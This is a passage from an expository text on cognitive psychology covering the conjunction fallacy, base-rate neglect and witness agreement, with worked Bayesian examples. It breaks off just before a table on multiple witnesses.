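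Another 58 students compared the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller with the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance convinced 65% of them. In interviews, most of the untrained participants did not try to defend their answers. One accepted the rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." The remark could support either side of the dispute, since an opinion about Linda may not be a judgment of probability.

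### Doctors, tennis and dice

Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists medical problems to see whether experts do better in their own field. One problem described a woman with a blood clot in the lung, a condition in which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very untypical. When both options were on the list, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the typical and untypical symptoms together as more likely than the untypical one alone. Of the 62 doctors asked how they had interpreted the single symptom, 60 said they had assumed it was one of several the patient had.

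Another 24 doctors discussed their own errors as a group. Most seemed surprised and dismayed, and they did not defend their answers. Tversky and Kahneman reserve the word "fallacy" for errors like these, which people agree they should have known better than to make once the errors are explained. People who have misunderstood a question tend to say that they knew the answer all along.

The tennis version used Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title. In October 1980, 93 people ranked the probability of possible results if he reached the next year's final, and 72% ranked "lose the first set but win the match" above "lose the first set". Another 56 students looked at set-by-set results and marked which predictions each one fulfilled. Almost all read the predictions literally, counting a match Borg lost after losing the first set as "lose the first set". This is good evidence that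 the wording was clear, though marking finished results may encourage a more literal reading than guessing about the future does.

A dice problem did not use the word "probable". A die has four green faces and two red ones, and a student wins $25 if a chosen sequence appears in 20 rolls. The sequence green-red-green-red-red-red contains the shorter red-green-red-red-red, so it cannot win unless the shorter one does. Even so, 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who played for imaginary money. The longer sequence has a larger share of green, so it looks more like the output of a mostly green die.

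Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, repeat a suggestion that students may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens, not their order. If so, the longer option is the better bet, because the chance of two greens in six rolls is 0.082, while the chance of one green in five is 0.041.

### When one event explains the other

In all these problems, the added detail resembles a personality, a typical patient, a champion or a die. Feminism does not explain why Linda would work in a bank, and Tversky and Kahneman note that the stereotypes of feminist and bank teller are mildly incompatible, so Linda is an imperfect example of a good story. Tversky and Kahneman's second mechanism is closer to narrative coherence, because one event supplies a cause or a motive for the other and people judge the pair by the strength of that link.

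In the clearest test, Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55, and 58% chose the second. Another 90 students read a version that split the two facts between unrelated men, so that Mr F. had had a heart attack and Mr G. was over 55. Only 29% of them made the error. Each fact was as probable as before, and both versions used the words "probable" and "and", so the link between age and heart attacks seems to account for much of the difference.

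The students who broke the rule had not simply estimated how common heart attacks are *among* men over 55. Tversky and Kahneman checked this with a version that asked for percentages. Students who broke the rule estimated, on average, that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack, while students who were asked directly about men over 55 estimated that 59% of them had had one.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described Mr P., a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling who is under police investigation. When one option said that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When it said that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did, although the longer statement excludes revenge, self-defence and every other motive. Tversky and Kahneman found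 that a motive has this effect when it is a reasonable explanation, fairly likely in itself and not obvious. An obvious motive adds little because readers have already thought of it.

The same pattern appeared in forecasts. Students put the chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983 at 2.2%, and the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood at 3.1%. The professional forecasters in Istanbul rated an invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break as more probable than the break alone. They also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall together with a steep rise in oil prices a probability of 0.36%.

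Separate groups made these forecasts, so, as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, forecasters who never saw the invasion mentioned could not have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion". But the averages do not show which group was further from the truth. Forecasters who read the story may have overrated its likelihood, or those who saw only the suspension may have underrated its likelihood because they could not think how it would come about. In the second case, the story helped by supplying a cause that forecasters would otherwise have missed.

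### What people hear in "probable"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that the participants were reasoning well about a different question. Dictionaries list "plausible" and "credible" as meanings of "probable", along with the mathematical one. People in conversation also expect what they hear to be relevant. If the question were only about mathematical probability, nobody would need the description of Linda, because the conjunction rule settles the answer without it. Participants therefore have some reason to choose a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant.

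In their first study, 18 students in Munich answered the Linda problem and then explained "probability" as if to someone who did not know the word. Fifteen committed the fallacy, and 12 of those gave no mathematical explanation. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common explanation was "possibility". The students explained the word after answering, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

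A second study tested the theory by first asking students to rate how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a use. The theory predicted that students would then take "probable" to mean something other than "typical", because asking for the same answer twice would be pointless. The rate of the fallacy fell from 88% to 59%, and among students who were thinking aloud it fell from 82% to 27%.

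This is the best test of the wording account, but Tversky and Kahneman's theory could also explain the result. People who substitute resemblance for probability may stop doing so after having to report the two separately. Also, not everyone who changed their answer discovered the rule. Twelve of the students thinking aloud gave a logical reason for ranking the feminist bank teller last. Five of them mentioned that she belongs to the larger class of bank tellers, and the other seven thought that no such woman could exist.

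### Counting people

Tversky and Kahneman had already found a much more effective change of wording. In the health survey, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages. The rate fell to 25% when they estimated how many of 100 men had had a heart attack and how many were both over 55 and had had one. It fell to 11% when they also estimated the number of men over 55. A similar change helps people use base rates.

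Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave students a frequency version of the Linda problem, asking how many of 200 women like her were bank tellers, feminists or both. None of 20 students violated the conjunction rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. They estimate that violation rates are usually about 70 percentage points lower in the frequency version than in the probability version. Roughly 30 of those points come from asking for estimates instead of rankings, and they attribute the rest to the word "frequency", which nearly everyone understands mathematically.

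Tversky and Kahneman instead argued that counting individuals makes it easy to see one group inside another. To compare the two explanations, Hertwig and Gigerenzer removed the number 200 and described Linda alone before asking about women like her. The error rate was still only 16%. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that Linda, picked from among them, was a bank teller, the error rate was 67%. The wording clearly matters, but "how many of these women" still brings a group to mind even without a stated size, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the wording from the effect of picturing a group.

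Whichever explanation is right, the fallacy is limited evidence about people's abilities, because the frequency result shows that most people can apply the conjunction rule when a question makes them think of a set of people. News stories and lawyers' arguments seldom make people think this way.

### Ruling out the misreadings

*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review chapter, describes how later researchers tried to block each misreading. They added the option "bank teller but not a feminist" to the list so that people would not read "bank teller" that way. They avoided the word "probable" by letting people bet real money on future events. They clarified "and" by reminding people that both events must happen for the bet to pay, or checked afterwards how people had understood it, using a diagram of overlapping circles. Error rates fell below those of the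 original Linda problem, but most participants still made the error.

Money may make people more careful, but it does not remove the fallacy on its own. Charness, Karni and Levin found in 2010 that the error became less common when people could consult one another. One person who notices the conjunction rule can explain it to the others, and it is easy to accept once explained.

### An experiment designed by both sides

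The argument over "and" led to a joint study. Hertwig had pointed out that "and" can add groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He asked separate groups of 30 students in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Three in ten of those who saw the "and" version asked unprompted which meaning it had.

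Kahneman accepted that "and" could be ambiguous but did not believe that this had caused the error. He and Hertwig designed new experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They reported the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is awkward but cannot mean the two groups added together. Kahneman predicted that people would still give too high a number.

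Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one target description. The experiments also varied the number of filler descriptions. The average estimates were:

| Target description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Feminist bank tellers, with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Feminist bank tellers, with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

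The first experiment, with one filler, supported Kahneman. Hertwig then suggested removing the filler, and the conjunction effect disappeared for "and are" but not for "and", as his theory implied. Kahneman responded with five fillers and an instruction to rank the descriptions before estimating, and the effect came back for both phrases. Nobody had predicted that the fillers would matter so much.

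Kahneman proposed that comparing descriptions encourages people to picture a typical member of each group, while they read a single description more carefully. He admitted he thought of this only after seeing the results. Hertwig noticed that the estimate for feminist bank tellers with "and are" had hardly changed between the last two experiments. The effect had returned because the estimate for plain bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3. Hertwig also warned against drawing conclusions about consistency from people who never see both questions. The last experiment used students at a different university, which makes its numbers harder to compare with those from the earlier experiments.

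Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" is only one cause of the error in frequency questions, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override judgment by resemblance, but neither gave up his general view.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people and a preregistered plan in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a mixed outcome. The effect appeared again for Linda, and the results did not support the idea that the ambiguity of "and" caused it. The effect did not appear for James, a rebellious artist's son whom participants had to imagine as a Republican. The original collaboration had also found no effect for James in its first experiment. The error is real, but it depends on the character as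 well as the question.

### Support mistaken for probability

People may be accurately estimating something other than probability. *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori, 2007) proposes that they report support, which is how far the evidence raises or lowers the probability of a claim. Evidence can support "A and B" more than it supports A, even though "A and B" is less probable.

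Invented numbers show how. Suppose that 1,000 women in a population of 100,000 fit Linda's description.

| | Among all 100,000 women | Among the 1,000 who fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 2,000 (2%) | 10 (1%) |
| Feminist bank tellers | 200 (0.2%) | 6 (0.6%) |

Learning that a woman fits the description halves the probability that she is a bank teller and triples the probability that she is a feminist bank teller, so the description is evidence against the first claim and for the second. She is still more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because ten of the women who fit the description are bank tellers and only six of those ten are feminists.

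With T for bank teller, F for feminist and E for the description, the general relation is

$$\frac{P(T \text{ and } F \mid E)}{P(T \text{ and } F)} = \frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(F \mid T \text{ and } E)}{P(F \mid T)}$$

In the example, 3 = 0.5 × 6. The 6 is the share of feminists among bank tellers who fit the description (60%) divided by their share among all bank tellers (10%). Adding a detail to a claim increases the support for it whenever the evidence makes that detail more probable. But adding "feminist" multiplies the claim's probability by 0.6, and such a multiplier can never exceed 1.

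One common measure of support is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It is about −0.70 for the bank teller and 1.10 for the feminist bank teller. Any reasonable measure would put them in the same order, because the evidence made the feminist bank teller more probable and the bank teller less probable than before. Crupi and colleagues prove a more general result that also holds across measures. They still regard choosing the feminist bank teller as a fallacy, because the question was about probability.

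The account also makes representativeness more precise. Critics complained that nobody had said exactly what makes an outcome representative, and one later proposal defines it with the same logarithm.

### The violinist's umbrella

To test the account, Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) looked for details that are probable but that the evidence doesn't support. Participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose which of three statements they thought most probable: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Participants thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since nearly everyone owns an umbrella. But the violin degree is evidence that O. gives music lessons, and it has little to do with owning an umbrella.

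Of the people who committed the fallacy, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% chose the ability to ski and 21% the driving licence. If people were averaging the probabilities of the two parts, or making random errors, the more probable details, the umbrella and the driving licence, should have attracted more of the wrong answers.

A problem given to doctors is closer to a story. A man has chronic anaemia, but his red blood cells are of normal size. Thalassaemia trait, an inherited blood disorder, usually makes the cells small, and alcoholism usually makes them large. Neither condition alone fits the test result well, but the two together could explain it. Of 82 experienced internists, 68% ranked the combination above thalassaemia trait, 60% ranked it above alcoholism, and 49% ranked it above both. The list included "thalassemia trait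 and no alcoholism" as a separate option, so the doctors had little reason to think that "thalassemia trait" ruled out alcoholism. They correctly saw that the two conditions together could explain the result, but they ranked the combination too high.

*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* also describes a test that did not use puzzles of this kind. Researchers surveyed 200 students at University College London about matters such as driving licences and cigars, and used the answers to calculate true probabilities. Other students then judged how probable each fact was for a male or female student, and how strongly the student's sex supported it. Their judgments of support were more accurate than their judgments of probability, more stable over about a week, and predicted the direction of errors in the probability judgments. In daily life, support and probability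 usually go together, so using one in place of the other often works.

The account also has critics. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) reports three experiments and concludes that support is at best a weak cause, since people do not always commit the fallacy when the conditions for it hold. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) identifies a confound in the tests by Tentori and colleagues, where details that the evidence supports are also more relevant to the conversation. Music lessons are natural to mention when describing a violinist, but an umbrella is odd enough that people may pass over it for that reason alone.

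### Sound estimates with noise

Costello and Watts (2014) proposed a simpler explanation in which people estimate probabilities soundly but with random error. In their model, a person recalls past cases and counts those in which an event happened, but misreads a few of them. If each case has a 10% chance of being misread, whether or not the event happened, the average estimate for an event with probability P is 0.8P + 0.1, which is too high for low probabilities and too low for high ones.

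Their best evidence is a case where the errors should cancel. The rules of probability require that

$$P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B) - P(A) - P(B) = 0$$

Suppose the four probabilities, in that order, are 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. With 10% noise, the average estimates are 0.34, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.50, and the total is still zero. People's real estimates also give a total close to zero, which would be a strange coincidence if they had no grasp of probability. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, acknowledge that this is the main support for the theory.

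Noise can also reverse the order of two estimates. Suppose A has a probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has 0.08, so the average estimates are 0.18 and 0.164. If each estimate varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate for "A and B" will be higher than the estimate for A about 41% of the time. If "A and B" has a probability of only 0.02, that happens about 18% of the time.

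If both estimates are equally noisy, the error rate cannot exceed 50%, but 85% of people made the error with Linda. Costello and Watts therefore allow slightly more noise for combined events. When that noise is 15%, the average estimate for "A and B" rises from 0.164 to 0.206, above the estimate for A.

The umbrella result is harder to explain with the noise theory. Noise should cause more errors when the added detail is more probable, because the two estimates are then closer together, but people preferred the less probable music lessons to the umbrella. Crupi and Tentori use recent experiments to challenge the theory's account of the conjunction fallacy. They add that even if noise did explain the fallacy, people's judgments would still be systematically biased.

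### Where coherence still counts as probability

On the noise account, coherence plays no part in the error, so a detail that improves the story should have no more effect than an equally probable one that does not. On the wording account, people deliberately report how coherent the story is because they think that is what "probable" means, and confusion arises when a listener takes the word in its mathematical sense. The wording account is a good defence of many people who answered the original Linda problem, but it is less convincing for forecasters who gave percentages, or for people who bet their own money on the better story after being reminded that both events had to happen.

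On both the resemblance and the support accounts, people mistake coherence for probability, and the support account describes the mistake most precisely. In the forecasts, an invasion and a diplomatic break each make the other more probable, so they are coherent under the definition that Dahlman and Mackor explore. On the support account, people would correctly see that the two events support each other but mistakenly treat that support as the probability that both will happen. In the Linda problem, the support comes from her description, and her being a bank teller and her being a feminist do little to make each other more probable.

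Most of the argument has nevertheless been about Linda. Researchers have tested the causal problems less thoroughly, although these matter more for stories. Tversky and Kahneman also chose their problems to produce errors, so their percentages do not show how often people make such errors elsewhere. They regard violations of the conjunction rule as a symptom of a wider tendency to overrate whatever is representative. A person can overrate a good story without comparing it with a shorter one, and only independent knowledge of how often such things happen will reveal the mistake.

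## Engineers, lawyers and taxi cabs: when base rates are ignored

People often have that independent knowledge but make little use of it. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 171 people that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful engineers and lawyers and written a short sketch of each. One group read that there were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other read the reverse. Both groups read the same five sketches, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. The instructions promised a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel.

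One sketch described Jack, a careful, conservative married man of 45 with four children and no interest in politics, who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Nobody knows how much more often such a sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer, so nobody can say what the right answer for Jack is. But the design makes it possible to check the two groups against each other. If the sketch fits engineers R times as well as lawyers, Bayes' theorem multiplies each group's prior odds by the same R, which cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's:

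$$\frac{(70/30) \times R}{(30/70) \times R} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^2 \approx 5.44$$

Whatever R is, the odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the group with 70 engineers as in the other group. For example, if people who read "30 engineers" give Jack a 50% chance of being an engineer, people who read "70 engineers" should give him about an 84% chance.

The average estimates over the five sketches were 50% and 55%. The gap was statistically reliable, so the participants gave the base rate some weight, but for every sketch the effect was closer to zero than to the size Bayes' theorem requires. Tversky and Kahneman's later summary, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described the two groups' judgments as "essentially the same". Much of the later debate has been about whether a small effect should count as no effect.

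The participants understood the base rate well enough to answer 30% and 70%, correctly, when the last question asked about a man picked at random, with no description. They did worse with Dick, who is 30, married, able, motivated and well liked. Kahneman and Tversky wrote his sketch to reveal nothing about his profession, so the right answers were again 30% and 70%, but the median was 50% in both groups. Dick resembles an engineer and a lawyer equally, so people who judge by resemblance will call it an even chance. However, *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports that in one similar experiment people relied entirely on the base rate when the sketch was uninformative, and that in most others they gave it some weight.

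Participants neglected base rates even when they had little faith in the sketches. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 graduate students in psychology a sketch of Tom W., a tidy, rather mechanical young man who liked corny puns and science fiction. The sketch was based on projective tests Tom had taken while still at school. Such tests infer personality from how people interpret vague images and similar material, and the students expected predictions based on them to be right only about 23% of the time. Even so, more than 95% of the students thought Tom more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although another group had estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities or education. In a further experiment, people who learned that predictions from such sketches were seldom right became less confident, but their rankings moved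 no closer to the base rates.

### The taxi-cab problem

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the taxi-cab problem in 1972. It is more of a story than the personality sketches in the engineer-lawyer problem, because it has an event, a culprit and a witness. Unlike the engineer-lawyer problem, it also has a definite answer, at least on the usual assumptions.

A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In that city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness in similar conditions, and the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

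Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Blue, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 are Green, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of them Blue. That makes 29 cabs that the witness would call Blue, of which only 12 are:

$$P(\text{Blue} \mid \text{witness says Blue}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.15}{0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.12}{0.29} \approx 0.41$$

The cab was more likely Green, even though the witness said it was Blue. But when people estimate the probability that it was Blue, their most common answer, and the median, is 0.80, which is the witness's accuracy.

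Without the witness, nearly everyone gives 0.15 as the probability that the cab was Blue. Tversky and Kahneman also told some people that a witness had identified the colour, without revealing which colour, and asked how likely it was that the witness had said Blue. The typical answer was again 0.15, but the correct one is 0.29, because it includes those 17 Green cabs that the witness would call Blue. People seem to use one number at a time and leave the false alarms out of both calculations.

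Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because doctors also ignore base rates in problems with no witness or character description. Researchers at Harvard Medical School told 60 doctors and senior students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is positive for 5% of healthy people, then asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. If the test catches every case, the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95%.

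### Base rates with a cause behind them

A small change to the cab problem makes people take the base rate more seriously. In the new version the two companies are roughly equal in size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents. The correct answer is still 0.41. People's answers varied widely, with a median of 0.60, about halfway between the correct answer and the usual wrong one.

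Tversky and Kahneman call the accident figure a causal base rate because it suggests a cause that makes a particular outcome more likely in each individual case. If Green cabs have most of the accidents, their drivers are presumably reckless, and a reckless driver fits a story about a hit-and-run. The share of cabs on the road is an incidental base rate because it makes a Green culprit more probable without giving any particular Green cab a reason to crash.

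A careful person could trust green cabs' share of accidents more than their share of the fleet, even though both lead to the same calculation. The share of the fleet gives the right prior only if the two companies' cabs are equally likely to hit someone and drive away. The share of accidents already takes most of any such difference into account.

Experiments by the psychologist Icek Ajzen are less open to this objection. Participants estimated the chance that a student of a given ability had passed an exam. Some read either that 75% of the class had passed or that 75% had failed, which implies that the exam was easy or hard. Others read that a researcher had deliberately chosen a sample with one of these pass rates. The pass rate in a chosen sample is not evidence of how hard the exam was, but it is just as informative about a student from that sample. Estimates differed between the high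 and low pass rates by 0.34 when the rates described the class and by 0.12 when they described a chosen sample. When Ajzen asked which of two courses a student would choose, the courses' actual popularity shifted estimates by 0.29, while the make-up of a chosen sample had no reliable effect.

People also have to notice the cause behind a base rate before they will use it. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida, people learned that few participants in an earlier study had helped a stranger in distress. They then watched a short film of one participant and predicted what that person had done, and the statistic made no difference to their predictions. Tversky and Kahneman think people concluded that the earlier study had happened to recruit callous people, when they should have concluded that the situation discouraged helping. The base rate had some influence in later experiments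 that stressed how typical the participants were.

People sometimes use a base rate even when it has no causal link to the outcome. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel replaced the witness's report with the information that the cab had an intercom, a device fitted in 80% of one company's cabs and 20% of the other's. The base rate was still only the companies' shares of the fleet, but the median answer was 0.48, close to correct. Bar-Hillel argued that an intercom, like a base rate, describes a class of cabs, whereas the witness's report is about the particular cab. The effect of causal base rates may be less dependable than the original results imply, since the psychologist Steven Sloman later failed to reproduce it with one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems.

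### Numbers with no place in the model

Tversky and Kahneman treat the preference for causes as a source of error. Krynski (2006) argues in a doctoral thesis, *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning and Judgment*, that it is mostly a strength. On this view, people first use general knowledge to build a causal model, a mental representation of what causes what. They then match the given statistics to the parts of the model those statistics describe, and use the model to work out the probability in question. People do this fairly well, but have trouble when a statistic doesn't describe any part of the model.

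Krynski's main example is a screening test for breast cancer. About 2% of the women have cancer, and most of these test positive. A woman without cancer has a 6% chance of testing positive. The probability of cancer after a positive result is therefore about 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. The 2% is easy to fit into a causal model because cancer causes positive results, but the 6% is harder to fit because it describes positive results with no apparent cause.

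Krynski gave half the participants a version that explained the false positives by saying that 6% of the women without cancer have a harmless cyst that looks like a tumour on the X-ray. A second experiment used less convenient numbers. A third used the cab problem and blamed misidentifications on faded paint rather than witness error, so that 20% of each company's cabs looked like the other company's. In each comparison, both versions had the same base rate and required calculations of about equal difficulty.

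| Problem | Version | Correct | Ignored the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, simple numbers | False positives | 16 of 76 | 19 of 76 |
| | Cysts | 31 of 79 | 3 of 79 |
| Screening, harder numbers | False positives | 4 of 29 | 7 of 29 |
| | Cysts | 11 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Cabs | Mistaken witness | 2 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| | Faded paint | 11 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

These results don't fit Tversky and Kahneman's account well. The fleet's colours are still an incidental base rate in the faded-paint version, yet people used them. In the first screening experiment, most of the people who seemed to ignore the base rate answered 94%, which is 100% minus 6%. That would be correct if 6% of positive results were false, so they had probably misread the false-positive rate rather than preferred a good story to a statistic.

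Krynski suggests a more generous reading of the original cab problem. What people see depends partly on what they expect, so a witness who knows that most cabs are Green will want a clearer view before saying "Blue". Krynski cites an analysis in which such a witness is right about 80% of the time when saying "Blue", over a wide range of base rates. The simplest version gives about 71% when 15% of cabs are Blue, still far above 41%. On this reading, the witness has already used the base rate, and a juror who applied it again would count it twice. Krynski admits that nobody knows whether participants had anything like this in mind.

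The theory also implies that people should sometimes ignore a base rate, and Krynski tested this on 152 students. In one scenario, the CIA forms a team for a mission that needs women. Most of the team is under 5 feet 7 inches because most women are short. There is no reason to expect the few men on it to be shorter than average, because the agency did not choose them by height. In the other scenario, the mission needs short agents, so the team is mostly women. The men on this team probably are shorter than average. Both teams are mostly short, but that fact is evidence about a man's height only on the second team. In each condition, the most common answer was the one that follows from the causal model.

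Krynski uses the same logic to defend the participants in the engineer-lawyer study. If personality influences career, and nobody has explained how the 100 people were chosen, the mix of professions has no obvious place in the model. But a panel that "interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers" most likely chose them by profession. Profession then has the same role as height on the second team, so Krynski's own logic seems to imply that the participants should have used the base rate.

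Later work supports the theory only in part. When psychologists repeated the cyst experiment, the new wording helped people who were already good with numbers but did little for the rest. Another experiment was designed to separate a statistic's causal role from its strength as evidence. People gave base rates too little weight even when these had a causal interpretation, though it also mattered whether the other evidence was causal.

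### Counting patients

Changing the format of the numbers can lead people to use base rates, even without adding a cause. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argue that nobody can say whether the mind has a procedure for Bayesian inference without specifying what format of information the procedure uses. They propose natural frequencies, which are the counts a person would collect by watching cases one after another.

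In one problem about screening for bowel cancer, 0.3% of people have the disease, and the test detects 50% of cases but is also positive for 3% of healthy people. When 24 experienced doctors saw the problem in these percentages, their estimates of the probability of cancer after a positive test ranged from 1% to 99%. In natural frequencies, 30 of every 10,000 people have the cancer and 15 of them test positive, as do about 300 of the other 9,970. So 15 of the 315 people who test positive have cancer, or just under 5%.

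Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) tested doctors on four diagnostic problems. When the problems used frequencies, 46% of the doctors found the Bayesian answer, more than when they used probabilities. Frequencies improved results on all four problems, but over half the answers were still wrong. Other researchers reworded the Harvard question about the one-in-1,000 disease, and 76% of participants answered correctly, or 92% with the most successful version.

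The counts help partly because they already contain the base rate. The 15 is small and the 300 is large because few people have the disease and many do not, so people don't have to remember to multiply by 0.003. Krynski objects that counts make the arithmetic easier, so better performance with them is poor evidence that the mind evolved to handle frequencies. Even if that is right, people who fail with percentages can often reason correctly about groups of cases, as with the frequency version of the Linda problem.

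### Which base rate?

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argues that psychologists have overstated the fallacy. He reviews the experiments, including the engineer-lawyer study, and concludes that people almost always use base rates. He finds that people use them more when they have learned them from experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the details of the case.

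"Almost always used" and "largely ignored" can describe the same data. The 5-point gap between 50% and 55% shows that people gave the base rate some weight, but it is far smaller than Bayes' theorem requires. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a commentary on Koehler's article, calls his critique persuasive but probably overstated, and defends both laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' theorem as a standard.

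His objection to that standard is harder to answer. Outside the laboratory, base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable, and the first difficulty is choosing the reference class, the group of cases in which to count. The cab problem gives the colours of all the cabs in the city, but the relevant group might be the cabs working that night, those in that district, or those whose drivers would flee an accident. If the Green company sends most of its fleet home at dusk, and half the cabs on the road at night are Blue, the probability that the witness was right is 0.80, the supposedly fallacious answer. If only 5% are Blue at night, it is 0.17. Someone who doubts that the citywide figure applies has a reason to rely on the witness, but we cannot tell from an answer of 0.80 whether the person had that doubt or never thought about the cabs.

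The reference class in the engineer-lawyer study should not be in dispute, because the sketches were supposedly drawn at random from a known group of 100. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) point out in *Presentation and Content* that the group's 30–70 split gives the right priors only if people think of the sketches as random draws. Anyone who doubted the cover story was right, at least about Dick's sketch, which Kahneman and Tversky had written for the study. But such doubt should have left people unsure of the priors, and it is not obvious why it would lead them to give a man who fits both professions equally well a 50% chance of being an engineer.

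In *Issues for the next generation of base rate research*, his reply to commentators, Koehler reports agreement that there is no simple, general base-rate fallacy, and that it is more useful to find out when people give base rates more or less weight. Repetition seems to affect that weight. Tversky and Kahneman note that people who make many predictions in a row, especially if they learn the outcomes, tend to match their answers to how often each outcome occurs.

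## Agreeing witnesses: when coherence is evidence of truth

In the taxi-cab problem, the probability of a Blue cab was 0.41 after one witness said "Blue". If a second witness, equally accurate and out of contact with the first, also said "Blue", the probability would rise to 0.74. People are right to find this kind of agreement persuasive, and it is the strongest argument for trusting coherence.

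The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument that agreement can be evidence of truth in 1946. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may support the story only slightly, and the story may already be improbable. But a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so several false witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one, while truthful witnesses would agree without any coincidence. Lewis compares agreement among false witnesses to drawing the one white marble from a very large collection several times in a row.

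Lewis used the argument to defend memory. One faint recollection from the age of five deserves little trust, but many that fit together may deserve a lot. In 1985 the philosopher Laurence BonJour extended the argument to beliefs that occur to people without inference, such as the belief that there is a red book on the table.

### Two witnesses and ten suspects

Suppose one of ten people committed a crime, and each is equally likely to be guilty. A witness names the guilty person with probability *p* and each of the nine innocent people with probability (1 − *p*)/9. Two witnesses who have not influenced each other both name Smith.

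If Smith is guilty, the probability of this is *p*². If Smith is innocent, both witnesses must have made the same mistake, which has a probability of ((1 − *p*)/9)². The prior odds of Smith's guilt are 1 to 9, so the odds form of Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{both name Smith})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{both name Smith})} = \frac{p^2}{\left(\frac{1-p}{9}\right)^2} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{9p^2}{(1-p)^2}$$

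Turning the odds into a probability gives

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{both name Smith}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2/9}$$

If each witness is right half the time, this is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.028) = 0.9. In 1,000 such crimes, both witnesses name the guilty person 250 times and the same innocent person about 28 times. They disagree in the rest, so when they agree, they are right nine times out of ten.

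Witnesses who are right only 10% of the time do no better than chance. In 1,000 crimes they agree on the guilty person 10 times and on an innocent person 90 times, so the probability that the person they agree on is guilty remains 0.1.

If the second witness copies the first, they agree in all 1,000 cases and are right in 500. The probability that their shared answer is right stays at 0.5, the same as with one witness. If there is a one in five chance that the second witness copied, and the witness is otherwise independent, the probability is 0.71, compared with 0.9 for two fully independent witnesses.

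Each further independent witness who names Smith multiplies the odds by 9*p*/(1 − *p*). This table shows how the probability of Smith's guilt grows:

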